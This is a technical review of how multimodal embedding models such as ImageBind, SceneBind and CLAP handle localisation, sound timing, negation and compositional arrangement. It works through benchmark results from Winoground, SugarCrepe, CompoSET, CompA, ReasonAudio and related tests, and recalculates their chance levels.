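In ImageBind's best-known example of localisation, an object detector finds a dog when prompted with a bark. Girdhar and colleagues used Detic, which finds regions in a picture and labels them by comparing each one with CLIP embeddings of class names. They replaced those embeddings with ImageBind's audio embeddings and changed nothing else.

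The paper shows a few successful examples but reports no accuracy score and no tests with unrelated sounds. Detic separates the dog from its surroundings, and the bark only replaces the word "dog", so there is no reason to expect Detic to identify which of two dogs is barking.

Hamilton and colleagues measured how well ImageBind locates objects in photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with detailed object outlines. They prompted ImageBind and DenseAV with sounds. ImageBind, using patch similarities, had a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 18.1%, compared with 24.2% for DenseAV.

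That figure understates what ImageBind can do. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) made the heat map differently, by calculating how strongly the match between image and sound depended on the attention given to each patch and averaging the results over the encoder's layers. With this method, the same ImageBind model reached 38.9%, well above DenseAV. ImageBind's summary vector therefore depends on the right part of the picture, even though its patch vectors don't line up with the sound.

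The photographs in ADE20K have no soundtracks, so the prompts can't be recordings of the scenes. The test can therefore only measure whether a model finds the kind of thing that makes a sound, rather than the particular thing that made it, which is again coarse matching.

### SceneBind: a vector for the scene and one for each object

*SceneBind* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, July 2026) presents a model meant to represent where things are as well as what they are. The model uses binaural recordings, which have one channel for each ear. A sound from the left usually reaches the left ear sooner and louder, so the recording contains information about direction that a single channel lacks.

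#### The data

The researchers started with 21,927 binaural videos. Google's Gemini model proposed short events, described each object, and estimated its direction (seven zones from left to right), height (five zones from high to low) and distance (four ranges). Gemini can't perceive binaural cues, so these estimates came mainly from the picture. ImageBind and CLAP models then checked whether the image and the sound supported each description. The final training set has 38,430 clips with 207,836 objects, and each clip pairs two seconds of sound with one frame. Four people reviewed the test clips, correcting locations and removing unclear examples, which left 1,066 clips.

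#### The model

SceneBind uses existing frozen encoders to identify what is in the picture and the sound. A small new encoder compares the loudness and phase of the two audio channels to work out direction. From these, the model produces one global vector for the scene and 50 object slots. Each slot contains:

- a vector for what the object is
- probabilities for its direction, height and distance
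- a confidence score between 0 and 1

The slots have no fixed order, so during training an algorithm pairs them one-to-one with the annotated objects, choosing the pairing with the best total match. The loss then trains each paired slot to match its object's content and location. Another part of the loss treats the other objects in the same scene as wrong candidates, so the model learns to distinguish them. An ordinary contrastive loss aligns the global vectors.

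#### How it compares two scenes

To compare two scenes, SceneBind first calculates the cosine similarity of their global vectors. It then compares slots for the 50 best candidates. The location agreement between two slots is

ρ = (2 × direction + height + distance) / 4

Each term is the probability that two independent draws, one from each slot's probabilities, fall in the same zone. The slot score is ρ times the cosine similarity of the two content vectors. Each query slot is paired with its best match, and pairs with higher confidence get more weight in the average.

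Suppose the query is a recording of a dog barking on the left, and two photographs each show a dog and a cat. The dog is on the left in the first photograph and on the right in the second. In both, the bark and dog slots have a content similarity of 0.6, a height agreement of 0.9 and a distance agreement of 0.6. If the direction agreement is 0.8 for the first photograph and 0.05 for the second, ρ is 0.78 and 0.40, and the slot scores are 0.47 and 0.24. The cat on the left of the second photograph would score only 0.16 if it had the same location agreement as the dog in the first photograph but a content similarity to the bark of 0.2.

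Each slot keeps content and location together, so the score changes when two objects swap places. The usual contrastive loss does not guarantee this for a single vector.

#### The results

All scores below are R@1. The fine-tuned models had extra training on SceneBind's data, with the locations written into the text.

| Model | Between sound and image | Same kind of event, different location | Views of the same 360° scenes |
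|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.1 | about 10 | about 2 |
| ImageBind | 7.8 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| ImageBind, fine-tuned | 19.3 | 10.4 | 18.8 |
| SpatialCLAP with SigLIP2, fine-tuned | 16.1 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| SceneBind | 21.8 | 28.9 | 29.3 |

Chen and colleagues don't give chance levels, but these can be calculated from the number of candidates. Searches between sound and image cover 1,040 clips. In the second test, each query describes an object and its location, and the candidates all contain the same kind of event in different places. There is a median of 10 candidates per query and a mean of 11.75. ImageBind's score of 10.6 is therefore about chance, while SceneBind's 28.9 is nearly three times as high. The third test has about 45 candidates per query, and its chance level of 2% assumes that only one is correct.

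Object slots contribute little to the first result. SceneBind scored 21.3 with its global vectors alone and 21.8 with the slots added. Fine-tuning ImageBind on the same data closed most of the gap, so SceneBind's lead over the original ImageBind comes mainly from training data. For location, fine-tuning ImageBind made no difference, but adding the slots raised SceneBind's average over two location measures from 25.4 to 38.4.

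The comparison on location is uneven, however. ImageBind takes only one audio channel, and none of the baselines can output a direction or distance. They have to compare a whole clip with a sentence that includes the location. The missing channel can't fully explain ImageBind's result, since about half of the location queries searched images, in which left and right are visible. SpatialCLAP, which receives binaural sound, also scored 10.6 after fine-tuning. Most of the baselines' weights stayed frozen during this training, so a single-vector model trained fully for the task might do better.

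In the third test, the candidates are views of a 360° video in different directions, each with matching sound. Fine-tuned ImageBind averaged 18.8, well above chance. Turning the camera changes which objects are in view, so a model can rule out some candidates by content alone. SceneBind's lead over fine-tuned ImageBind was much larger between sound and text (30.1 to 10.2) than between sound and image (25.7 to 23.3).

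SceneBind's own ability to ground objects is limited. In the second test, it ranks each candidate by the slot whose location fits the query best, whatever that slot contains, so a high rank doesn't prove that it found the right object in the right place. In a separate test that checks both, the model is given a description of an object and must find a matching slot and get its direction, height and distance all correct. It succeeded 20.1% of the time from sound and 19.1% from images, which is far better than picking at random from the 140 possible combinations of zones. From sound, it chose the correct side, left or right, only 62.7% of the time.

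One ablation shows that scene retrieval depends little on grounding. Removing the part of the loss that trains slots to identify each object lowered grounding accuracy from 19.6% to 8.8% but raised the average scene retrieval score from 34.7 to 36.0.

The slots were useful for localisation in first-person videos, a task SceneBind had not been trained on. It reached an overlap of at least 0.2 in 52.7% of cases and at least 0.4 in 19.5%, compared with 38.7% and 10.5% for the best earlier method. But because the model receives only one frame and about two seconds of sound, it can't follow an object as it moves or tell which of two events far apart in time came first.

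### Finding the moment

An embedding for a whole recording doesn't show when a sound happens. PE-A-Frame, which Vyas and colleagues made by further training PE-AV, keeps a separate vector for each frame, a piece of sound lasting 1/25 of a second. To find a bark, the model takes the dot product of each frame's vector with the vector for "dog barking" and converts it into a probability as PE-AV does. If the probabilities are high for frames 50 to 74 and low elsewhere, the bark lasts from 2 to 3 seconds into the recording.

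The training data mark which sounds are active in each frame. They include about 1,200 hours of real recordings and 12,800 hours of synthetic mixtures, whose timing is known because a computer combined separate sounds. One loss teaches the model when a described sound occurs within its own recording. A second loss compares the recording with descriptions from the rest of the batch, so the model also learns which sounds are absent. Training used the first loss for 70% of steps. Using it more often made the model better at timing sounds that were present but caused more false alarms.

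The main score, PSDS, ranges from 0 to 1. With the settings used here, at least 70% of a detection must fall within the real event, and detections must cover at least 70% of that event. For a bark from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds, a detection from 2.2 to 3.2 seconds would count, but one from 2.5 to 3.5 would not. The "all classes" score penalises false alarms for absent sounds, while the "target sounds" score covers only sounds that are present.

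| Test | PE-A-Frame | FlexSED | FLAM | PretrainedSED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet-Strong, all classes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| AudioSet-Strong, target sounds | 0.61 | 0.58 | – | 0.52 |
| DESED, all classes | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.09 | – |
| DESED, target sounds | 0.58 | 0.27 | – | – |
| UrbanSED, all classes | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.30 | – |
| UrbanSED, target sounds | 0.22 | 0.11 | – | – |

PE-A-Frame had the best target-sound score on all three datasets, and its lead was largest on DESED, which consists of real recordings. But when false alarms counted, PretrainedSED, which can detect only a fixed list of classes, beat PE-A-Frame on AudioSet-Strong, and FLAM beat it easily on UrbanSED, a synthetic dataset that FLAM had trained on.

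Vyas and colleagues also trained a medium-sized version from scratch, without PE-AV's earlier training on matching whole clips with captions. On DESED, its all-classes score fell from 0.39 to 0.10, but its target-sound score fell only from 0.56 to 0.52. AudioSet-Strong showed a similar pattern, though on UrbanSED both scores fell sharply. On DESED and AudioSet-Strong, the earlier training mostly helped the model recognise which sounds were present, and the model could learn their timing largely from the frame labels.

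A program could tell that a bark came before a meow by using PE-A-Frame to locate each sound and then comparing the start times. The comparison would happen outside the embedding space, and PE-A-Frame would need a separate text query for each sound. PE-A-Frame also receives no video, so it can mark when a dog barked but can't connect the bark with the dog on the left of the screen.

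## Can the models tell apart scenes with the same parts arranged differently?

Researchers have built many tests that use hard negatives to check whether models can distinguish different arrangements of the same parts. The first tests used pictures and captions, and some of their results apply almost directly to ImageBind. Tests of sound came later, and hardly any combine sound, pictures and text.

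### Matching two pictures with two captions

Winoground, from 2022, set the pattern for many later tests. It has 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Suppose one picture shows a black dog and a white cat, the other shows a white dog and a black cat, and a model gives these made-up similarities:

| | "a black dog and a white cat" | "a white dog and a black cat" |
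|---|---|---|
| Picture with the black dog | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Picture with the white dog | 0.28 | 0.30 |

A model passes the text score if each picture is closer to its own caption than to the other one. It passes the image score if each caption is closer to its own picture than to the other one, and the group score if it passes both. This model fails all three scores on this item because the picture with the black dog is closer to the wrong caption, and the caption about the white dog is closer to the wrong picture.

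Random similarities would give text and image scores of 25% each. They would give a group score of 16.7%, because only four of the 24 possible rankings of the four similarities put the two correct pairings in the top two places.

Many models score below chance on such tests, but a model can do so even when its similarities contain some information about the arrangement. In the table, the correct pairings add up to 0.61 and the wrong ones to 0.60, so the similarities slightly favor the right arrangement. But both pictures are closer to the second caption, and both captions are closer to the first picture. These fixed preferences hide the small difference between the sums. A model with such preferences and no information about the arrangement would score 0%, not the 16.7% expected by chance.

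Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, found that a small version of CLIP usually chose "left of" over "right of" on What's Up, a test of prepositions, whichever side the object was on. The model preferred the correct caption to its opposite 90.7% of the time when one object was to the left of another, but only 11.2% of the time when it was to the right. Its group score for left and right was 0%.

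### Captions that give the answer away

It is hard to find pictures that match both arrangements of a caption, so many larger tests use one picture with a true caption and one or more false ones. ARO creates the false captions by rule, either swapping two words of the true caption or shuffling its words. This can produce sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse", which anyone can reject without looking at the picture.

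*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps by giving the captions, without the pictures, to two text models. Vera rates how plausible a statement is, and the other model rates its grammar. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar tests, at least one of these text models beat all 17 versions of CLIP. On ARO's attribute task, Vera scored 82.6%, while the best CLIP model scored 63.4%.

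SugarCrepe was their attempt to remove the shortcut. They had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible false captions, then manually removed any that happened to be true of the picture. Finally, they balanced the remaining pairs. For example, if the true caption was more plausible by a certain amount in 30 pairs, and the false caption was more plausible by the same amount in 10, they kept 10 of each. They did this for plausibility and grammar together. Both text models score about 50%, or chance, on the final 7,512 pairs. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) also found that text-only methods fail on SugarCrepe.

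Without the shortcut, some of the apparent progress disappeared. Training CLIP on captions with swapped words raised its accuracy from 68.8% to 94.5% on swaps generated by rules, but only from 70.8% to 76.2% on SugarCrepe's swaps.

The balancing removed only the clues that the two text models measure. In more than a third of the pairs, ChatGPT made the false caption by adding an object or an attribute, which usually makes it longer than the true one. *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that preferring the shorter caption is therefore almost enough to answer these questions, since only 35 of the pairs have captions of equal length. Some newer tests check for such clues directly. For *Auto-Comp* (2026), researchers asked a language model to choose between the captions without seeing the picture, and concluded that the wording did not reveal the answer.

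### How ImageBind's image and text encoders score

Hsieh et al. and Delisle and Perona both tested OpenCLIP's ViT-H-14, which was trained on two billion captioned images. It is the same type and size as ImageBind's frozen image and text encoders, and is probably the same model. If so, ImageBind would get the same scores on any test that uses only images and text.

| Test | What differs | ViT-H-14 | Chance |
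|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group score | Order of the words | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| ARO | Two objects swapped in a relation | 50.3% | 50% |
| ARO | Attributes of two objects swapped | 62.9% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe | One object replaced | 96.5% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe | One attribute replaced | 84.8% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe | One relation replaced | 71.8% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe | Two objects swapped | 67.5% | 50% |
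| SugarCrepe | Two attributes swapped | 73.1% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe | An object added | 92.1% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe | An attribute added | 85.8% | 50% |
| CompoSET, group score | Colour of one object changed | 28.8% | 16.7% |
| CompoSET, group score | Colours of two objects swapped | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| CompoSET, group score | Positions of two objects swapped | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| CompoSET, group score | One object removed | 1.6% | 16.7% |

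On SugarCrepe, ViT-H-14 almost always rejects a caption that names an object that isn't in the picture. It does much worse when the false caption rearranges the parts of the true one, although people score 99% or 100% on those swaps.

Winoground results are harder to interpret because some items also require common sense or the ability to notice small visual details. Using a larger model makes little difference. *VladVA* (2024) reports a group score of 12.0% for OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG-14, which has about two and a half times as many parameters.

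CompoSET gives the cleanest comparison between recognising which parts are in a scene and recognising how they are arranged. Delisle and Perona had an image generator make 1,776 edits to 80 realistic scenes, each changing a single detail. The edits altered 8% of the pixels on average, compared with about 97% between the paired pictures in Winoground and similar tests. Winoground pairs unrelated photographs, so its pictures differ in many ways besides the one being tested. In a colour change, a red tin might become blue, and a model can spot this by checking which colours are present. That check doesn't help with a colour swap, where two objects exchange colours. ViT-H-14 scores 28.8% on colour changes and 1.6% on colour swaps.

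None of the 22 models scored above chance on CompoSET overall, and the best reached 13.9%. One of them, Jina-embeddings-v4, is adapted from a generative language model that accepts images, but it scored only 8.5%. On colour swaps, DreamLIP, which learned from detailed captions, scored 18.6%, and no other model scored above 5.8%.

Delisle and Perona interpret the very low swap scores as a sign that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours. But a fixed preference for one caption or one picture, like the preference for "left of", would also push the group score towards zero. CLIP's embeddings of a scene and its edited version have an average cosine similarity of 0.986, so even a weak preference could outweigh the tiny difference between them.

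Such preferences could also help explain why the same model gets 73.1% on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps. SugarCrepe has only one picture per item, so a model gets the item right if its text encoder favours the true caption. Without a second picture, we can't see whether it would have made the same choice regardless. Koishigarina and colleagues also used one picture and two captions, but their pictures were computer-generated scenes of two objects, where neither caption is more natural than the other. CLIP chose the right caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three datasets.

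### Sounds in a different order

*CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) applied the two-by-two test to sound. It first showed why the usual retrieval tests are not enough. Shuffling the words of the captions in AudioCaps and Clotho lowered CLAP's R@1 by an average of only 0.04 (presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, so four percentage points). Most of the test recordings also contain only one kind of sound, so they can't test whether a model recognizes the order of different sounds.

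CompA has two parts. CompA-order has 400 items made from AudioSet recordings. Each item has two recordings of the same two sounds in opposite orders, such as a tiger growling before or after a person speaks, and 100 items also have a third recording in which the sounds overlap. CompA-attribute has 200 items in which two sounds swap a property, such as who or what makes them. Real examples are rare, so this part uses generated audio that experts checked.

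| | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attribute: text | Attribute: audio | Attribute: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 91.2% | 87.4% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| Chance, as reported | 19.7% | 19.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLAP (Elizalde and colleagues) | 22.8% | 8.4% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| CLAP (Wu and colleagues) | 24.0% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 34.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
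| CompA-CLAP | 40.7% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 44.3% | 22.5% | 15.1% |

The text score measures whether a model picks the right caption for each recording, and the audio score measures whether it picks the right recording for each caption. The text scores are only marginally better than chance, which is how Ghosh and colleagues describe existing models, but the audio and group scores are far below chance. The most likely reason is again a fixed preference. If a model rates one of the two recordings as closer to both captions, perhaps because its sounds are clearer, it picks that recording both times and always fails the audio test.

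The reported chance level for the order group score is also slightly too high. An item with three recordings has nine similarities, and random similarities would meet all the conditions one time in 60. Combining these items with the 300 ordinary ones gives a chance level of about 12.9%. Both existing CLAP models still score well below that.

The researchers trained their own model, CompA-CLAP, on captions with the order or attributes changed. Its group score of 33.9% on order shows that an embedding can keep some information about order if training rewards it. But its attribute score is still slightly below chance.

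Overlapping sounds are difficult even for models that don't reduce a recording to one vector. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PolyBench*, tested generative models, which answer questions in text, on 728 real recordings with overlapping sounds. The best of them on most tasks, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, had these accuracies:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count the different kinds of sound | 57.5% |
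| Find when sounds first overlap | 63.4% |
| Name the sound that lasts longest | 68.5% |
| Name the sound that overlaps with a given one | 77.9% |

Some of these errors must come from difficulty hearing or reasoning about mixed sounds, rather than from compressing the recording into an embedding. PolyBench has no matching questions about recordings without overlap, so it is hard to tell how much the overlap adds to the difficulty of these four tasks.

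In a fifth task, the models had to say whether another sound occurred at the same time as a given one. The answer was always yes in the original recordings, so a model could score well by always saying yes. R1-AQA, another generative model, scored 90.4%. When the researchers added recordings without overlap, its accuracy fell to 42.6%, because it said yes to most of those as well. Qwen3-Omni scored 83.1% on the mixed set.

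### Sounds that are absent

People often search for one sound without another, such as rain without thunder. *The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) converted AudioCaps and Clotho into tests of such requests. A language model listed the sounds in each caption and proposed others plausible in the same scene. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B then checked the recording and rejected any proposed sound that it detected. A person reviewed 460 of the remaining sounds and agreed that 445 were absent.

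The retrieval test adds a phrase to the original caption naming a sound that is absent from the recording, as in "A dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech". The correct recording stays the same, and the added words are true of it. Yet the average R@1 of eight models fell from 34.1% to 26.1% on AudioCaps and from 16.1% to 14.4% on Clotho. Part of the drop could come from the queries being longer and reworded, since the test includes no equally long queries without a negation.

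The multiple-choice test gives stronger evidence. The model has to choose the caption closest to a recording from four options, so random guessing would give 25%. Kuan and Lee used three types of question:

| What the correct option mentions | AudioCaps | Clotho |
|---|---|---|
| Only sounds that are present | 67.4–85.4% | 41.1–75.0% |
| A sound that is absent | 0.2–1.1% | 1.9–7.1% |
| Sounds that are present and one that is absent | 14.0–51.3% | 19.7–49.9% |

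The ranges cover all eight models, including WAVE-7B, which its developers adapted from a multimodal language model. WAVE-7B got 0.9% of the absent-sound questions right on AudioCaps and 5.3% on Clotho.

Accuracy this close to zero requires a consistent mistake. Suppose a recording contains barking but no meowing, and the caption options include "there is no meowing" and "there is no barking". A model that responds only to the sounds named in a caption will choose "there is no barking", because that caption mentions the sound in the recording.

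To check this explanation, Kuan and Lee mixed recordings from ESC-50 into 1,000 pairs that differed only in whether one sound was present. They then used five versions of CLAP to compare each pair with a query that asked for the sound and one that used "no" to exclude it. When the query asked for the sound, the recording that contained it scored 0.072 higher in cosine similarity, on average, than the one without it. When the query excluded the sound, the recording that contained it should have scored lower, but it still scored 0.018 higher. Subtracting a small part of the unwanted sound's embedding from the query improved retrieval only slightly.

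OpenCLIP's ViT-H-14 has a similar problem with pictures. Its group score is 1.6% on CompoSET's removed-object examples, whose captions use phrases such as "no glass bottle".

### ReasonAudio: searching for relations between sounds

In the largest of these sound tests, a model has to find the right clip in a whole collection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAudio*, started with 200 short recordings that each contain one clear sound, such as a bark. They combined up to eight of these at a time into 10,000 clips, 6,000 with the sounds in sequence and 4,000 with some of them overlapping. Because a program assembled the clips, the researchers knew exactly when each sound started and stopped. They then generated 1,000 queries from templates, 200 for each of five tasks:

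- **Negation:** the clip must contain certain sounds and not others.
- **Order:** the sounds must occur in a given sequence.
- **Overlap:** the sounds must occur at the same time.
- **Duration:** a sound must last for a given time.
- **Mix:** the clip must satisfy several of these conditions.

A sixth task, called Natural, has 1,000 real recordings from AudioSet and 100 handwritten queries that combine conditions. This brings the total to 1,100 queries and 11,000 clips.

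The table shows how often each model ranked a correct clip first. The overall score averages this measure and nDCG@10 across the six tasks. OmniEmbed-7B is an adapted language model, like LCO-Embedding and e5-omni.

| Model | Negation | Order | Overlap | Duration | Mix | Natural | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniEmbed-7B | 5.5% | 24.5% | 18.0% | 6.5% | 28.0% | 16.0% | 20.7 |
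| LCO-Embedding-7B | 2.0% | 23.0% | 29.5% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 10.0% | 18.5 |
| e5-omni-7B | 10.0% | 22.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 16.5 |
| LCO-Embedding-3B | 3.0% | 16.0% | 21.5% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 15.7 |
| CLAP | 2.0% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 19.0% | 10.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1 |
| Wav2CLIP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4 |

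Zhang and colleagues also tried turning each clip into a text description and searching the descriptions. The four systems of this kind scored between 1.9 and 3.6 overall.

Three human annotators chose the best of six clips for each query, and their accuracy ranged from 82% for order to 100% for negation and duration. Choosing from six clips is much easier than searching 10,000, so these figures show only that the queries make sense and have recognisable answers.

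Nearly all the models' scores are low, but most are far above chance. The average order query has 1.6 correct clips out of 10,000, so random guessing would succeed about 0.02% of the time. Duration is the most striking failure, because the average query has 46 correct clips, yet the best model ranks one of them first only 14.5% of the time.

It is hard to tell from these scores whether a model misidentified the sounds or failed to capture how they were related. To separate the two, the researchers replaced every clip with an accurate written description of its sounds and their timing, and searched the descriptions with a text embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding. It ranked a correct description first for 65.0% of order queries, 89.0% of overlap queries and 98.5% of mix queries, so much of the difficulty on those tasks comes from recognising the sounds. But it did so for only 17.5% of negation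 queries and 38.0% of duration queries, so it has trouble with these conditions even though it has no sound to interpret.

The high score on mix queries is surprising because these queries combine several conditions. One possible explanation is that they name more sounds, which makes coarse matching easier.

### Choosing between two clips with the same sounds

Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that depends much less on recognising sounds. For each of 160 queries, the model chose between two clips that both contained the required sounds, but only one clip met all the conditions. In a negation item, for example, both clips might contain a bark and rain, but one would also contain the thunder that the query excludes.

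OmniEmbed-7B chose whichever of two clips had an embedding closer to the query's. The researchers compared it with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B-Thinker, the generative model it was built from, which received the query and chose between the same two clips. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Ability | OmniEmbed-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B-Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| Order | 67.5% | 85.0% |
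| Overlap | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Duration | about 42.5% | about 45.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 70.6% |

People averaged 95.6% overall and 97.5% on duration. Zhang and colleagues report only that the two models scored below 50% on duration, so the duration figures in the table are calculated from the averages.

Each ability has only 40 queries, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The duration scores are within one standard error of chance. The 17.5-point gap on order is suggestive but could be partly luck, and the gap on overlap is negligible. The 45-point gap on negation is much too large to be due to chance.

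OmniEmbed-7B's results differ sharply by ability, although its average of 53.8% is close to chance. It scored about two standard errors above chance on order and three above on overlap, so its embeddings probably contain some information about timing. On negation, it chose the wrong clip in 28 of 40 cases. This fits Kuan and Lee's explanation, because the wrong clip contains everything mentioned in the query, including the sound that should be absent.

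The comparison with the generative model shows that OmniEmbed-7B's weakness on negation isn't due to the model it started from, but not where the ability was lost. Contrastive training may have changed what the model represents, or the information may be present but not affect the cosine similarity. The generative model also had the advantage of processing the query and both clips together.

### Tests that combine sound, picture and text

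In all the tests above, the model matches text with either pictures or sound. A test of whether a model can identify which of two visible animals made a sound needs wrong candidates that contain the same animals and sounds, and differ from the correct one only in which animal made which sound. A limited search of the literature found no such test for embedding models.

The closest experiment uses generative models. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) combined the picture from one video with the sound from another and measured which input contributed more to each word of the model's description. In all nine models, words for the event on screen depended mainly on the picture. Words for the event in the soundtrack depended mainly on the sound in the six models that produced enough of them to analyse. These models can therefore keep visual and audio information separate. But the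 two events in each combination were different, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can match a sound to the right one of two similar objects.

Direct tests of ImageBind are rare too. *Clink! Chop! Thud!* (2025) tested ImageBind and LanguageBind on finding which actions make a sound. This task tests whether a sound and an action belong together rather than how several sounds and actions are arranged. The nearest thing to a hard-negative test of ImageBind is the SceneBind location test by Chen and colleagues, where ImageBind did no better than guessing.

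The evidence about ImageBind is therefore strongest for images and text, where it very probably shares ViT-H-14's weaknesses. For sound, its difficulty with order and negation is inferred from other models. CLAP scored below chance on order even though it learned from direct pairs of sound and text, and ImageBind's training rewarded preserving the order of sounds even less.

Wav2CLIP is the model in ReasonAudio most like ImageBind, but it is much worse at recognising sounds, so its near-zero scores are weak evidence of how ImageBind would handle relations.

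A full test could use two dogs of the same breed, one black and one white. The black dog barks first in one film, and the white dog barks first in the other. Each film is paired with two soundtracks, one with a deep bark followed by a high one and the other with the same barks in the opposite order, which makes four clips. The caption "the black dog has the deeper bark" is true of two clips, but each film and each soundtrack appears in one true clip and one false one, so neither the picture nor the sound alone is enough to tell whether the caption is true. A system that adds the caption's similarity to the film and its similarity to the soundtrack can't rank both true clips above both false ones, because the two pairs contain the same films and soundtracks and therefore have the same total score.

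## Does adding embeddings combine their meanings?

In one of ImageBind's best-known demonstrations, a picture of fruit on a table and a recording of chirping birds together retrieve a photograph of birds among fruit. The system adds the two embeddings and finds the images closest to the sum. Girdhar and colleagues call this "emergent compositionality" and expect it to make many other tasks possible. They give a few selected examples but no success rate. The photographs came from ImageNet, which is large enough that it probably contains some picture of birds and fruit, so the examples don't show how often the method works.

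### What a sum ranks highest

Let a be the embedding of the picture, b the embedding of the sound and c the embedding of a candidate image, all with length 1. Multiplying out gives

(a + b)·c = a·c + b·c

Cosine similarity also divides by the length of a + b, but that length is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Halving both embeddings first, as ImageBind's demonstration does, doesn't affect it either. Ranking images by their similarity to the sum therefore gives the same list as running two ordinary searches, one for each input, and adding the scores.

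Suppose someone combines a photo of a cat with a recording of a bark, hoping to find a picture of a cat and a dog. These similarities are made up:

| Candidate | To the cat photo | To the bark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A different cat, alone | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| A dog, alone | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| The same cat, a moment later | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

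The picture of both animals scores higher than the first two pictures of one animal, as in the fruit and birdsong example. But it scores lower than the near-duplicate of the cat photo, because one strong match outweighs two moderate ones. This could happen often when a query combines a picture with a sound, because two similar photographs can have a cosine similarity close to 1, while the frames and soundtrack of a typical video have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 in ImageBind.

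Giving the sound more weight can help. In this example, the picture of both animals ranks first if the bark has between about 1.3 and 2.9 times the weight of the photo. But the best weighting varies. ImageBind's search of MSR-VTT worked best when the frames had 19 times the weight of the sound.

Adding embeddings with equal weights cannot express order, because a + b = b + a. If someone adds the embeddings of a bark and a meow to find a recording of a bark followed by a meow, the query is the same as for a meow followed by a bark. Both searches therefore return the same list, even if the candidates' embeddings contain perfect information about order. Similarly, the embeddings of "barking", "dog", "silent" and "cat" have the same sum whether the dog or the cat is barking.

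### Do audio embeddings add up?

Adding embeddings should work better if an encoder's representation of a mixture of sounds reflects each sound's separate contribution. *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations* (Chen, Steers and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests of this, using ten-second synthetic scenes with one to four sources. Each source is a repeating tone with one of eight timbres, pitches, repetition rates and loudness levels.

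The first test, A-COAT, measures whether adding the same sources to different scenes changes the embeddings in the same way. With everyday sounds in place of the synthetic tones, one scene might contain rain and another traffic, and the test would add the same bark to both. If z is the embedding of a scene, the score is the cosine similarity between these two differences:

z(rain and bark) − z(rain) and z(traffic and bark) − z(traffic)

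If the bark shifts the first embedding by (0.1, 0.4) and the second by (0.4, 0.1), the score is 0.08/0.17, or 0.47. A score of 1 means the shifts point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The second test, A-TRE, measures how well a small network can predict a scene's embedding from a list of its sources and their attributes. The network learns a vector for each of the 32 attribute values and adds the four that describe each source. A one-layer Transformer then combines these sums into a predicted embedding. After training on 8,000 scenes, the network predicts the embeddings of 1,000 new ones, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings.

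| Encoder | How it learned | A-COAT | A-TRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Reconstructing hidden parts of a spectrogram | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| BEATs | Predicting hidden parts of a sound | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| CLAP | Matching sound with text | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Whisper | Transcribing speech | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| AF-Whisper | Adapting Whisper to a language model | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| PANNs | Classifying sounds | 0.27 | 0.93 |
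| PaSST | Classifying sounds | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Shortened waveform | No training | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Random vectors | No training | 0.00 | 0.00 |

AudioMAE scored highest on both tests. CLAP did nearly as well on A-COAT but was among the weaker models on A-TRE. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching sound with text gives CLAP an embedding space in which differences between scenes add up, but makes the model less sensitive to acoustic detail.

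Even AudioMAE's A-COAT score corresponds to an angle of about 66° between the two shifts, so the effect of adding a sound depends heavily on what else is in the scene. For every encoder except BEATs, the shifts became less consistent as scenes became more varied.

A high A-COAT score doesn't guarantee a useful embedding. The shortened waveform, which is just the recording reduced to 768 numbers, scores 1.00 because sound waves add up when sources play together. Its low A-TRE score shows why the benchmark needs a second test.

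The A-TRE scores near 1 could also be misleading, because a network can score well without using the attributes if all of an encoder's embeddings point in roughly the same direction. For example, if the embeddings of any two scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.98, a network that always predicted the average embedding would score about 0.99. Neither untrained baseline tests for this. A-COAT is less vulnerable because subtracting one embedding from another removes whatever all the embeddings share.

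A-TRE also allows more than addition. If the network only added all the attribute vectors in a scene, it would make the same prediction for a loud high note with a quiet low note as for a quiet high note with a loud low note. The Transformer can distinguish these scenes, so a high score isn't evidence that addition is enough. ImageBind wasn't one of the encoders tested, and the benchmark covers only sound, so the results don't show how well adding a sound embedding to an image embedding combines their meanings.

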